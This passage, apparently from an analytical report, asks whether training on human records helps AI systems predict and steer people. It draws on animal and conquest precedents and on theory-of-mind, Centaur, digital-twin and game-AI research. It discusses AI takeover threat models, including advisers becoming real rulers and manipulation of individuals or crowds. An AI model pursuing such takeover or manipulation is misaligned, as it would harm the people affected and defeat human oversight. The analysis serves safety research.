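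The claim that humans took over without a detailed model of their rivals holds up well for apes. Their case also shows that dominance doesn't require persuasion, so the worry that AI could do to us what we did to gorillas doesn't depend on AI being charming. Making AI bad at persuasion would not remove that danger, because a system with enough control over physical resources could still harm us as a side effect, much as a farmer harms apes.

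### Neanderthals: predicting someone like yourself

Neanderthals are a different case because they were so much like us. They made tools, used fire and hunted large animals. They also interbred with modern humans, and most people whose ancestry lies outside Africa still carry a small percentage of Neanderthal DNA.

When two groups are this similar, each can predict the other by asking what it would do in the other's place. A band of humans who came across Neanderthals guarding a carcass could expect a fight by consulting their own feelings about food and strangers, without a theory of Neanderthal psychology. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrated this shortcut with the angry friend. The apes in the barrier experiment seem to have done something similar when they used their own experience to judge what a human could see.

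Neanderthals could presumably understand us too. Herrmann and colleagues think that the special human social skills probably hadn't developed in *Homo erectus* one to two million years ago. The lineages that led to Neanderthals and modern humans separated later than that, so both may have inherited some of these skills. If so, humans understood Neanderthals fairly well, but perhaps no better than Neanderthals understood them. Bostrom's suggestion that humans won by anticipating threats would then be right only if humans anticipated them better than a rival with nearly the same brain did, and no test can now establish that.

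No one knows how much Neanderthals and modern humans competed directly. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, and researchers have proposed several causes: a changing climate, small and inbred populations, absorption through interbreeding, and competition with modern humans. We can't tell from bones and stone tools whether one group ever persuaded another to leave an area.

The claim about early humans is therefore weakest here, but early humans and language models still differ in what they base their predictions on. Early humans could predict Neanderthals because the two were alike, but they knew only the few they met. A language model starts out with little resemblance to people but has records of millions of them. It is hard to say whether resemblance or records are the better basis for prediction in general, though only records would show, for example, how a tax office handles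 appeals.

### Prey, herds and dogs

Hunting and herding are the clearest evidence that humans have long understood some other species well enough to steer them. On the North American plains, hunters built lines of stone heaps that funnelled bison towards a cliff. In some accounts, a runner dressed in a calf's skin lured the herd forward. Duck hunters float wooden decoys, and moose hunters imitate a cow's call to bring a bull within range. These are good examples of manipulation, if we stretch the word to cover animals, because each trick deceives the animal or exploits a habit it can't easily break.

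People learned to manipulate bison by watching them, trying things, remembering what worked and teaching their children. Over generations, they built up knowledge that no single hunter could have collected. So observation can produce effective manipulation without any records from the target, if the manipulator has time and can recover from mistakes. An AI system without human data might learn about people this way, but it would have to do so by interacting with them, and they could notice its early, clumsy attempts. A system trained on human records can do much of this learning before it interacts with anyone.

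Domestication took this control further. Herders bred from the animals that were easiest to handle and ate the others, so over many generations they changed the animals as well as learning to manage them. Their great power over sheep and cattle again came from watching and selecting, and did not require anything like a full account of how a sheep sees the world.

Dogs learned to read people but did not come to dominate them. Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, and suggest it may be relevant that people have, in a sense, selected dogs to live in human cultures. Humans shaped dogs partly for their responsiveness to people, and dogs' skill with us has brought them food and shelter. This gives some support to Barnett, who asked why warnings about AI never use a golden retriever as their example animal.

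The example of dogs is limited support, though, because dogs have no hands, language or long-term plans to gain power, and generations of breeders removed the ones that bit. It shows that a species can be good at reading humans without becoming dangerous when its other abilities are modest and people control its breeding. We can't infer from it what happens when those other abilities grow too.

### Conquest among humans

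Because humans and apes differ so much, some writers look for precedents within our own species. Conquerors and the people they conquered had the same kind of mind, lived under governments and could talk to each other, so conquest is in some ways closer than the human-ape case to a contest between AI and humans. Kokotajlo's (2020) essay for AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, uses three cases to argue that a small force can sometimes take over a large part of the world quickly.

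Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage at their first meeting and gave orders through him for months. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had carried out a Portuguese plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and he fought states with gunpowder and far more wealth.

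Kokotajlo, who stresses that he is not a historian, thinks that better technology explains only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they knew the country much better than he did. He guesses that the Europeans also needed skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from experience. Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century capturing ports and building forts around Africa.

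Historians give a longer list of causes. *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, a chapter of a Macmillan history textbook, mentions the conquerors' boldness, their firepower and horses, and divisions within the two empires. It says the Spaniards used internal conflicts in Peru to form alliances with local peoples on their way to the capital, Cuzco. It also says that smallpox did as much as military resources and strategy to let Cortés take Tenochtitlán. Kokotajlo gives disease a smaller part. In replies to commenters, he says that it killed Cortés's allies too, that the defenders still put up an enormous fight, and that plague played no role in Afonso's success. This dispute matters because the more of the outcome disease explains, the less is left for cunning to explain, and the less the cases can show about understanding people.

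The conquerors needed other people's knowledge. Cortés could not speak Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs, so he relied on two interpreters. Malintzin, a woman whom a defeated Maya town had handed over to the Spaniards, translated Nahuatl into Maya, and Gerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard who had lived among the Maya after a shipwreck, translated Maya into Spanish. Pizarro's interpreters were young men whom the Spaniards had taken on an earlier voyage and taught Spanish. With interpreters, the newcomers could find out who resented paying tribute to whom. Allies such as the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, supplied information and most of the army.

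Kokotajlo infers from the conquerors' initial ignorance that an AI system could be dangerous even if it started with very little data about the world, as long as it learned quickly. This would make human data less important, since withholding it would only delay the system's learning. But the conquerors already understood people, even though they knew little about Mexico and Peru. They had known since childhood what fear, greed and wounded pride look like, and they had served kings, so they had a good idea of what capturing one would do. A system that had learned nothing from human records would lack this general knowledge as well as the local details. The conquests show that newcomers who already understand people can learn the local politics as they go, but they don't show that a system could do so with no initial model of people.

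As a reference class, the three cases have the same weakness as the pairs of animals discussed earlier, because nobody drew them at random. Kokotajlo has a partial defence, since he hadn't heard of Afonso when he began the essay, predicted that a third such story would exist, and then found it. He also argues that the conquerors did not have many failures. But Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast, later led some 300 men into the interior of Florida, and only four survivors made it back to Spanish Mexico. Any estimate of how often small forces succeed would have to include expeditions like his.

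The conquests are more informative than the gorillas in one respect, though, because they show newcomers using the institutions of the people they were conquering. Cortés ruled Tenochtitlán for a time through its captive emperor, and the Spaniards later governed Peru through Manco Inca, a puppet ruler. This worked because people were used to obeying the emperor, even when someone else was telling him what to say. But the arrangement was fragile, and Manco Inca escaped, raised a rebellion and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements before he gave up. Kokotajlo suggests an AI version in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

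Such advisers would start with an advantage that neither early humans nor the conquerors had. Cortés needed two interpreters, and months to learn who hated whom. A language model begins with the languages and a large store of our laws, histories, manuals and arguments. Companies and governments also voluntarily give it access to their offices. The rise of humans and these conquests cannot show how much that head start would help, because the newcomers won without it in every case.

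## How does training on human records teach a model to predict people, and how well does it do so?

Training on an enormous amount of human writing gives a language model an advantage in predicting people only if learning to predict the writing also teaches it to predict the writers. Whether it does depends on what the training rewards, and researchers can find out by testing how well the trained models predict people.

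### What a wrong guess costs

In pretraining, the program scores every prediction with a number called the loss. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that really came next, the loss for that token is

loss = −log₂ *p*(token | context),

where the context is the text so far. With a base-2 logarithm, the unit is the bit. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 1/2 costs one bit, and 1/4 costs two. Training works by bringing the average loss down.

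Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote stories like the following for an experiment in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* Sean puts his book in a box and goes to the kitchen. While he is away, Anna moves the book to a basket. Sean comes back, and the last sentence begins "Sean thinks the book is in the" and should end with "box".

Suppose a model has learned that the word must be one of the two containers, but ignores what Sean saw. It gives each a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit. A model that tracks Sean's belief might give "box" a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.15 bits. A model that tracks only the book's real location might give "box" 0.1, for a loss of 3.3 bits. Tracking the belief therefore reduces the loss by 0.85 bits compared with guessing evenly between the containers, and by more than 3 bits compared with assuming Sean knows where the book is.

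A model can learn that people have beliefs without being told, because adjustments that capture beliefs lower the loss, and training tends to keep such adjustments. But they rarely help, and if one word in 10,000 depends on a belief in this way, they lower the loss by an average of less than 0.0001 bits per word. Learning grammar lowers it far more, so a model would probably learn about beliefs late, if at all.

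Inferring who is writing brings more frequent savings. In principle, the best prediction averages over the kinds of writer who could have produced the text:

*p*(next word) = Σ *p*(writer | text so far) × *p*(next word | writer, text so far).

Suppose a product review opens by saying that the parcel came on Tuesday. Half of the reviewers who write this are pleased and half are annoyed, and the next word is "Great" for 30% of the pleased ones and 2% of the annoyed ones. The best probability for "Great" is then 16%. If the review adds that the parcel was a week late, and nine in ten reviewers who mention this are annoyed, the best probability drops to about 5%. A model that couldn't infer the reviewer's mood would still give 16%.

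Knowing what writers want also helps a model predict their text. After "The kitchen is", an estate agent's advertisement is more likely to continue with "cosy" than with "cramped", because the agent wants to sell the flat. Similarly, knowing procedure helps a model predict official documents. For example, it can predict a planning refusal better if it has learned which objections planning officers may take into account.

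The formula describes an ideal, and a real model need not contain a separate part that infers the writer. A commenter on *GPTs are predictors not imitators* quotes the pseudonymous author janus, who makes a similar distinction between the training objective and how people can use the trained model. In janus's account, the objective is the best possible inference from the text so far, and people can then generate text by sampling from the model's predictions one after another.

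### Predicting people without being one

Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of an actress who can predict every drunk in a bar while sober to argue that predicting many people is different from being one of them. In *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, Yudkowsky adds that predicting is harder. A schoolboy can write 7 × 8 = 54 by mistake, but a model predicting his answer has to account for the right answer, how often children get it wrong and which wrong answer they tend to give. Predicting the results section of a chemistry paper is harder still, because it depends on what happened in the flask, which the chemists didn't know in advance either. So, in principle, a model's skill need not stop at the level of the people who wrote the text.

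If this is right, a model could come to know people's mistakes better than the people who make them, and that knowledge would be useful for manipulation. But we can infer little from the difficulty of a task about what a limited system learns by attempting it. Guessing the randomly generated passwords in leaked files would also lower a model's loss, but nobody expects a model to learn to do that. Many human errors are also too irregular to be worth the effort of predicting.

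Another reply is that a model may predict people through human-like reasoning. A model often answers a hard question better if it first writes out the steps as a person would. This suggests that at least some of its ability comes from reproducing reasoning steps that people wrote down, which lead to correct answers for the same reason they do for people. A model may predict regular mistakes in the same way. If a pupil always forgets to carry the one, the easiest way to predict his answers is to do the sums without carrying.

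In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that efficient reasoning about a complicated, uncertain event rarely looks like a detailed replay of it, because the reasoner has to keep several possibilities open. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* warns against inferring much about how a model thinks from its training task, since people also predict what they will sense next, and this doesn't settle how they think.

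Either account supports the claim that human records teach an AI system about people. The system has a model of people whether it predicts them by calculating from the outside or by partly reasoning as they do. The dispute matters more for whether the system also acquires human character, which is a safety question.

### Ratings record what people approve of

Pretraining teaches a model what people write, whether or not anybody likes it. The ratings used in post-training are a second kind of human data, and they teach the model what people approve of.

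In a common version of the method, a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* so that

*p*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)).

If the two answers score equally, the predicted chance that the rater picks A is 50%, and if A leads by two points, it is 88%. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is now a person's choice between answers instead of the next word. Once the reward model predicts these choices well, developers train the language model to write answers that score highly.

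Suppose a user asks whether his poem is any good. In pretraining, the model has seen reviews of poems, encouraging letters from relatives and rejection slips. It then learns from ratings which of these responses people like to receive when they have just shared a poem. This knowledge is close to what Kumar and Garrabrant meant by a human model. Whether training on approval then leads to manipulation belongs in the discussion of safety.

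Trott and colleagues wanted to know how much models could learn from language alone. They left models trained on ratings out of their 2022 experiment because such training arguably adds a signal that is not in the statistics of language.

### Where does Sean think the book is?

Psychologists asked that question about children long before anyone asked it about machines. Children may learn that other people have beliefs partly by hearing verbs such as "know" and "think", and partly from experience or an inborn ability. A language model reads far more than any child hears, but it has no social life during pretraining. If it can handle the example of Sean and his book, language must be able to teach at least something about belief.

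Trott and colleagues wrote twelve new stories, so that the model could not have read them, and made sixteen versions of each. In half of the versions, the character sees the object move. Each story mentions both places twice, so counting mentions doesn't reveal the right answer. GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), gave the higher probability to the right place 74.5% of the time. People filled in the right word 82.7% of the time. GPT-3's probabilities did not fully explain how the character's knowledge affected people's answers. The researchers concluded that exposure to language may explain part of the human ability, but that something else also contributes.

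The gap between people and GPT-3 depends on which answers are counted. People's 82.7% score excludes 513 of the 1,156 recruited online, because they failed a check on whether they had read the story. Excluding only the answers that named neither place lowers people's score to 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. This version of GPT-3 had also received extra training on following instructions, so its score doesn't come from pretraining alone.

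*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models whose parameters anyone can download on the same stories. Only 14 responded reliably to what the character knew. The average score was 56.4%, and the best was 74.5%, the same as GPT-3's. Scores rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. Most of these models are much smaller than GPT-3, so the results are better evidence of how the skill grows with size than of what the largest systems can do.

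The ability to track beliefs seems to develop late in training. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested copies of models saved at different stages of training. In one family, which had trained on roughly a tenth as much text as the other, models of every size stayed at chance level. In the family with more text, the smallest model also stayed at chance level, and only the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models improved towards the end of the main stage of training. We would expect this pattern if belief-tracking reduces a model's loss only slightly, so that the model learns it only after more common patterns.

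The models had learned to rely partly on the wording of the stories. At the end of that stage, these two models got the false-belief stories right when the last sentence said that Sean "thinks" the book is somewhere, but did worse than chance when it said he "looks for" the book. The 13-billion-parameter model also became less accurate about characters who had seen the move if the sentence said "thinks". English speakers tend to say "he thinks it's in the box" when it isn't, and the model seems to have picked up that habit. The 41-model study found that people have the same bias to a similar degree. The model also made a mistake that people would be unlikely to make. When Rivière and colleagues asked about Anna, who moved the book and must know where it is, the model's answer depended partly on whether Sean had seen her move it.

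Post-training raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score on the hardest stories, those in which Sean is mistaken and the word "thinks" does not appear. This doesn't show that ratings caused the improvement, because post-training also includes example answers.

Larger models do better on the classic tests but still fail in odd ways. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports a study in which GPT-4 solved 75% of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. In one standard task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes the label. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version by the psychologist Tomer Ullman in which the bag is transparent. GPT-3.5, which could solve the original, still attributed the false belief to the person, who could now see the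 popcorn.

Models that reason at length before answering can make the opposite mistake from earlier models. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) includes results from a set of reworded Sally-and-Anne stories. GPT-4o was right on 38.5% of the false-belief stories and 80.5% of the true-belief stories, in which the character knows where the object is. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview was right on every false-belief story but only 36% of the true-belief ones. A system that always answered "where she last left it" would have similar results. Both OpenAI models scored about 98% on another test in the same table, so scores depend heavily on the test's wording and design.

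Hu and colleagues think researchers disagree so much because they are asking different questions. Some want to know whether a model gives the same answers as people, and others whether it reaches them by the same computation. For the argument about danger, the answers matter more, because a salesman who has learned by rote which line works on which customer can still make the sale. The computation matters indirectly, because it determines how well success on familiar cases carries over to new ones. Companies may also use published test questions to update their models, which would raise the score without improving the underlying skill.

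Much of the difficulty models have with longer stories is in keeping track of events. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a model translate each story into a list of simple actions, such as opening a cupboard or leaving a room. An ordinary program then tracked where everything was and who had seen it, and the model used that record to answer the question. On a test about people moving around a house, GPT-4o's score rose from 61.4% to 88.3%, while people scored 82.5%. On a test that mixed actions with conversation, its score rose from 41.8% to 88.8%, while people scored 93.5%. The record included who had seen what, so the program did part of the belief inference. Still, because a short program can largely fix this weakness, it is not a good reason to expect AI systems to remain bad at understanding people.

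These tests indicate that training on text teaches language models to track beliefs, and that more text and larger models improve this ability. The models also learn shortcuts that fail in ways no child would, so the tests don't show that they understand minds as we do.

### Centaur, and what real people chose

Predicting the choices of real people is a more direct test than answering questions about a character in a short story. For *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) collected records from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices, and wrote each session out in plain English. In a typical experiment, a person repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and sees after each try how much it paid. The researchers then further trained Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta, on these records. They counted the loss only on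 the words that stood for human choices, so that the model would learn to predict what people did and not how psychologists phrase instructions. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest, as well as on experiments it had not seen. One gave a familiar task a new cover story, with flying carpets in place of spaceships. Another had three options, where the closest tasks in the training data had two. A third required logical reasoning, which the training data did not include. The published scores are average losses, which the table converts into the typical probability each model gave to the choice a person actually made. The conversion makes the usual assumption that the losses use natural logarithms. The last column shows models that psychologists designed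 for particular kinds of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none tested |

Even without the extra training, Llama nearly matched models that specialists had designed to explain these experiments. It learned to do this from general text and any post-training, though the text may have included reports of some of the experiments. Training on records of human choices then improved its predictions further. This is good evidence that human data teaches a model to predict people, and that data about behaviour teaches it something that general writing doesn't. But 64% is far from certainty, and these are small decisions in artificial games.

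In one experiment, participants predicted how either people or an artificial opponent would act in simple economic games. When Centaur took the participant's place, it correctly predicted the people 64% of the time and the artificial opponent 35% of the time. Its skill seems to be specific to predicting humans, as the real participants' skill was.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), a critique of Centaur, distinguishes predicting a person's next choice from generating a whole series of choices, in which the model has to continue from its own previous answers. Prediction is much easier when the model can see what the person has just done, because someone who has pressed the left button nine times will probably press it again. In a task where the better option changes partway through, Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama did, but when the models generated whole series,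 Llama's behaviour looked more like the way people characteristically switch. Another task measures how people balance trying new options against sticking with good ones. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur explores much as people do when it runs by itself on this task, but its critics found that its behaviour departed substantially from the human data.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that Centaur's fundamental limitation is in understanding instructions. A model can predict many of a person's choices from earlier ones without understanding what the person was asked to do. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues ran their own tests and found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.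 O'Grady (2025), reporting for Science, adds that it could recall too many digits and gave superhuman reaction times. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur would probably fit any data with enough regularity, whether or not a human mind had produced them, and calls it a model of behaviour without cognition.

That last complaint is serious for anyone who wants a theory of the mind, but it matters less here because manipulating people requires predicting their behaviour, not explaining it. The failure to generate realistic sequences matters more. Suppose a system plans a ten-step conversation in advance, and each step depends on the one before. If it predicts each reply correctly 90% of the time, the whole plan works about 35% of the time. In a real conversation, though, the system receives each reply before it chooses its next message, so it mostly needs next-step prediction, which Centaur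 does well.

### Crowds are easier than people

Many social-science experiments randomly divide people into groups, show the groups different messages, and compare the average responses. The results describe groups rather than what any particular person will do. Anyone who wants to influence a large audience can use a prediction of the difference between the averages to choose which message to send.

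*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work of this kind, which found that language models can often predict the direction of an experimental effect but tend to overestimate its size. The exaggeration need not matter much to a campaigner choosing between two appeals for donations. If a model predicts that they will raise giving by 10% and 4%, when the true figures are 5% and 2%, the campaigner will still choose the better one. But the inflated figures would mislead someone deciding whether the campaign was worth its cost. Tests on well-known experiments can also overstate how well a model predicts, because the results may have been in its training data.

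To avoid that problem, Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a news article or apply for a job. They also tested whether a model can predict individuals, which is harder. A "digital twin" is a language model given a file on one real person and asked to answer as that person would. In these studies, each file held the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions about personality, reasoning, money and background. A total of 1,784 people took part, and each twin answered the same questions as its human counterpart.

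The twins predicted averages moderately well. Their mean answer differed from the people's mean answer by about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. Peng and colleagues calculate that this error is about as large as the error from surveying ten randomly chosen people and using their average to estimate everyone's. Ten people is a small survey, but a model can do the equivalent in seconds, for any question, without anyone knowing.

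The results for individuals were much worse. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. Correlation measures how closely higher answers from people go with higher answers from their twins. It is 0 if there is no relationship and 1 if the relationship is perfect.

| Basis for the answer | Accuracy | Correlation |
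|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model told 14 facts such as age, income and party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model told all 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The accuracy column makes the predictions look better than they are. If everyone answers 4, 5 or 6 on a seven-point scale, a model that always answers 5 scores at least 0.833 for every person without using any information about them. The full file improved accuracy by only 0.002 over the 14 facts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It did improve the correlation, but 0.197 is still weak. If answers follow a bell curve, a twin with that correlation would correctly predict whether someone is above or below average about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

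Two earlier studies of digital twins reported much better results, with accuracies that were 85% and 88% of how accurately people reproduce their own answers when asked again later. Peng and colleagues point out that both studies relied on a fairly narrow set of well-known questions. They also explain that one study reported a much higher correlation because it compared answers across the questions that one person answered, whereas Peng and colleagues compared answers across people for one question. Almost everyone likes holidays more than tax returns, so a twin that predicts this will correlate well with anybody across questions, even if it can't predict which of two people likes holidays more.

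*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found much the same with a different kind of data. It tested models that estimated people's personalities from their writing, and in many set-ups the estimates stayed close to the population average. Such estimates have a low average error because most people are near the average, but they fail for people who are unusually high or low on a trait. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, and only for some traits.

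Some of the mistakes are systematic. Peng and colleagues found that twins rely on stereotypes and behave more rationally than the people they represent, so a manipulator who trusted them would underestimate the weaknesses that manipulation exploits. The twins worked from a fixed questionnaire, whereas a chatbot can ask questions, see how someone responds and try again. The low scores are therefore evidence that today's models can't predict a stranger well from a file of personal data, but they are weaker evidence about what a model could learn in a long conversation.

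Small gains in accuracy also add up over many predictions. Guessing correctly 56% of the time instead of 50% means about 60,000 more correct guesses per million people. That is useful to a company that sends a million messages, but it helps very little when a system has to persuade one particular security guard.

### Predicting what organisations do

Predicting what an organisation will do is different from predicting a person or averaging the answers of a crowd. Whether a council grants a licence, for example, depends on its rules, its budget, who sits on the committee and what the committee did last year. Much of this is written down, so one might expect a language model to know it well.

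Forecasting is one way to check. Researchers ask a model for the probability of a political or economic event that hasn't happened yet, such as a vote in parliament or a change in interest rates, and wait. The outcome can't have been in the training text, which makes this a cleaner test than questions about the past. The usual measure is the Brier score,

(*p* − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better.

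Suppose a central bank changes its interest rate at three of its next ten meetings. A forecaster who knows only that the bank changes its rate about 30% of the time, and says 30% before every meeting, gets an average Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). A forecaster who understands how the bank responds to inflation might say 80% before the three changes and 10% before the other meetings, for an average of 0.019. Only the improvement over 0.21 might reflect knowledge of the bank.

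In public comparisons up to 2025, the best language models generally forecast better than ordinary members of the public and worse than the best human forecasters. Because the questions cover many countries and subjects, these results suggest that the models have a useful working knowledge of how governments and markets behave. But a good score doesn't show where the knowledge came from. A model that can search the news may repeat what bond traders expect of the central bank, and predicting a vote in parliament may need little more than a count of seats. Forecasting contests also cover public, heavily reported events, while the decisions of a procurement committee or a data centre's night shift leave few records for a model to learn from.

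Working inside an organisation also requires keeping track of who knows what, and acting on it. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu et al., 2026) tests this in a simulated house. Several AI agents have to complete a task together, but each can enter only some of the rooms, knows things the others don't and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent may need to realise that a partner can't see the kitchen and has to be told that the fridge is open. *EnactToM* includes only tasks that the agents could complete when they all knew everything, so failures should come mostly from trouble handling divided knowledge.

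On the harder half of the tasks, none of seven leading models solved any task in all three attempts, although on average they correctly answered 45% of questions about what their partners knew. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often report what others know without being able to use it. On the easier half, however, Google's Gemini Pro showed the opposite pattern, completing 39.2% of tasks but answering only 27.5% of the questions correctly. The score of zero on the harder half is also partly due to the design, because the program that wrote those tasks worked mainly from examples that leading models had already failed.

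The agents in that house were dealing with other AI systems, which may be harder or easier to predict than people. Human colleagues in an office ask what is going on, notice when something looks odd, and sometimes forward emails to the wrong person. A model has read many office emails, but nobody has yet measured how well it could run an office.

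## Do machines that learn from humans deal with humans better than machines that do not?

The third step of the argument is that a system with a model of people steers them better than an equally capable system without one. This is a separate claim from saying that it predicts them better. Games are a better test of the claim about steering than language models, because a language model that had never read human writing couldn't hold a conversation. Researchers can give one program only the rules of a game and let it learn by self-play, in which it plays against copies of itself. They can then train a similar program with records of human games and compare how well each does with people.

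Most of these comparisons date from 2017 to 2022, and the games are tiny compared with an office or an election. The results can test the principle, but they don't measure any current system.

### Go: winning without studying people

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles. It had first been trained to predict human experts' moves. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games. It began by playing at random, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations, guided by a neural network. Training then adjusted the network to match the moves the search selected and to predict the winner. Each improvement to the network improved the searches that followed.

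AlphaGo Zero trained without human data. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had trained on human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

These programs differed in more than their data, so Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict human experts' moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

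Game theory explains why. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, which means that one player's gain is always the other's loss. Let *u*(*π*, *σ*) be the average result for a player who uses strategy *π* against an opponent who uses strategy *σ*. The best result the player can guarantee is

*v* = max over *π* of min over *σ* of *u*(*π*, *σ*).

The player assumes that the opponent will find the best reply to any strategy, and picks the strategy that does best under that assumption. In a two-player zero-sum game, this is an equilibrium strategy. No opponent can push the player's average below *v*, so the player doesn't need to know anything about the opponent.

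In rock-paper-scissors, for example, playing each option a third of the time averages zero against any opponent, even a poor one. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and the other two options a quarter of the time each. A player who notices this can play paper every round, winning half the rounds and losing a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points per round. So a player doesn't need a model of the opponent to avoid losing on average, but having one can improve the score. AlphaGo Zero had little to gain from such a model because it was already winning nearly every game.

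In the online supplement to their book, under the heading *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use AlphaGo Zero to argue that human data does not set an upper limit on what AI can do. They concede that Go is much simpler than the real world. Go is also limited as evidence about skill at dealing with people, because the winner never needs the loser's help.

### Overcooked: a partner who won't do what you expect

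Overestimating a human's skill can be disastrous for a program that cooperates with that human, though it is harmless in competition. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. In a competitive game, a program chooses the branch where a perfect opponent would hold it to 3 points, and it gets 7 if the human blunders. In a cooperative game, the program chooses the branch where a perfect partner would help it to 8 points, but if the human blunders, they both get 1, the worst possible result.

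To test this, researchers built a simple version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, as many times as they can before time runs out. There were five kitchens, each with a different problem. In one, the cooks kept bumping into each other, and in another, neither could reach everything needed to make a soup.

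The researchers recorded roughly sixteen games between pairs of people for each kitchen. They used half of the recordings to train a small network to imitate human players, and then trained an agent to get the highest score with this imitation as its partner. They used the other half to train a separate imitation that stood in for people in tests. The rival agents had trained only with copies of themselves or with a changing population of other agents.

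The two rival agents, trained without a human model, scored very well when paired with agents like themselves and far worse with the human stand-in. The agent trained with a human model did much better with the stand-in. With real people, the pattern was the same but weaker. Sixty people, recruited online, each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored higher than both rivals in three kitchens and about the same as the better rival in the other two. Its overall lead over each rival was statistically significant.

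Carroll and colleagues describe how the agents trained without a human model went wrong. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one. When a human partner started filling the bottom pot, the agent waited for soup from the top. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents that had settled on walking clockwise kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with a human model used both pots and often let the human choose the route.

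These gains did not require a deep model of human psychology. The human model was a small network that often got stuck walking into things, so the researchers had it make a random move whenever it did. It helped because it was more accurate than the assumption that people play like a self-play agent. The advantage largely disappeared in the two kitchens where the imitation was worst. The researchers also tested planning programs, which work out a sequence of steps in advance, in two kitchens. A planner with an exact model of its partner did well, but one with a slightly different human model got caught in loops and could do much worse. A poor model of people can therefore hurt a system that relies on it too rigidly.

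The real people also helped the self-play agents by adapting to them. They learned, for instance, to get out of the corner that one agent kept walking through. This is probably part of why the difference was smaller with people than in simulation. People can often work out how to manage an odd but predictable machine, which reduces the disadvantage of a system trained without human data.

Carroll and colleagues consider whether the agent did better only because its training partner was erratic, in which case any clumsy partner, human or not, might have taught it to cope with surprises. They think this unlikely, since agents trained with a varied population also failed.

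In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent to play a cooperative game without using any human data. Its training partners were a population of self-play agents and copies of those agents saved earlier in their training. The early copies played badly, so the new agent had to learn to work with beginners as well as experts. People strongly preferred it as a partner to all the agents it was compared with.

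A system can learn to work with people without human records, at least in a game with few sensible ways to play. If its simulated partners are varied enough, some of them will behave roughly as people do. With human records, the system doesn't have to prepare for all the partners it will never meet.

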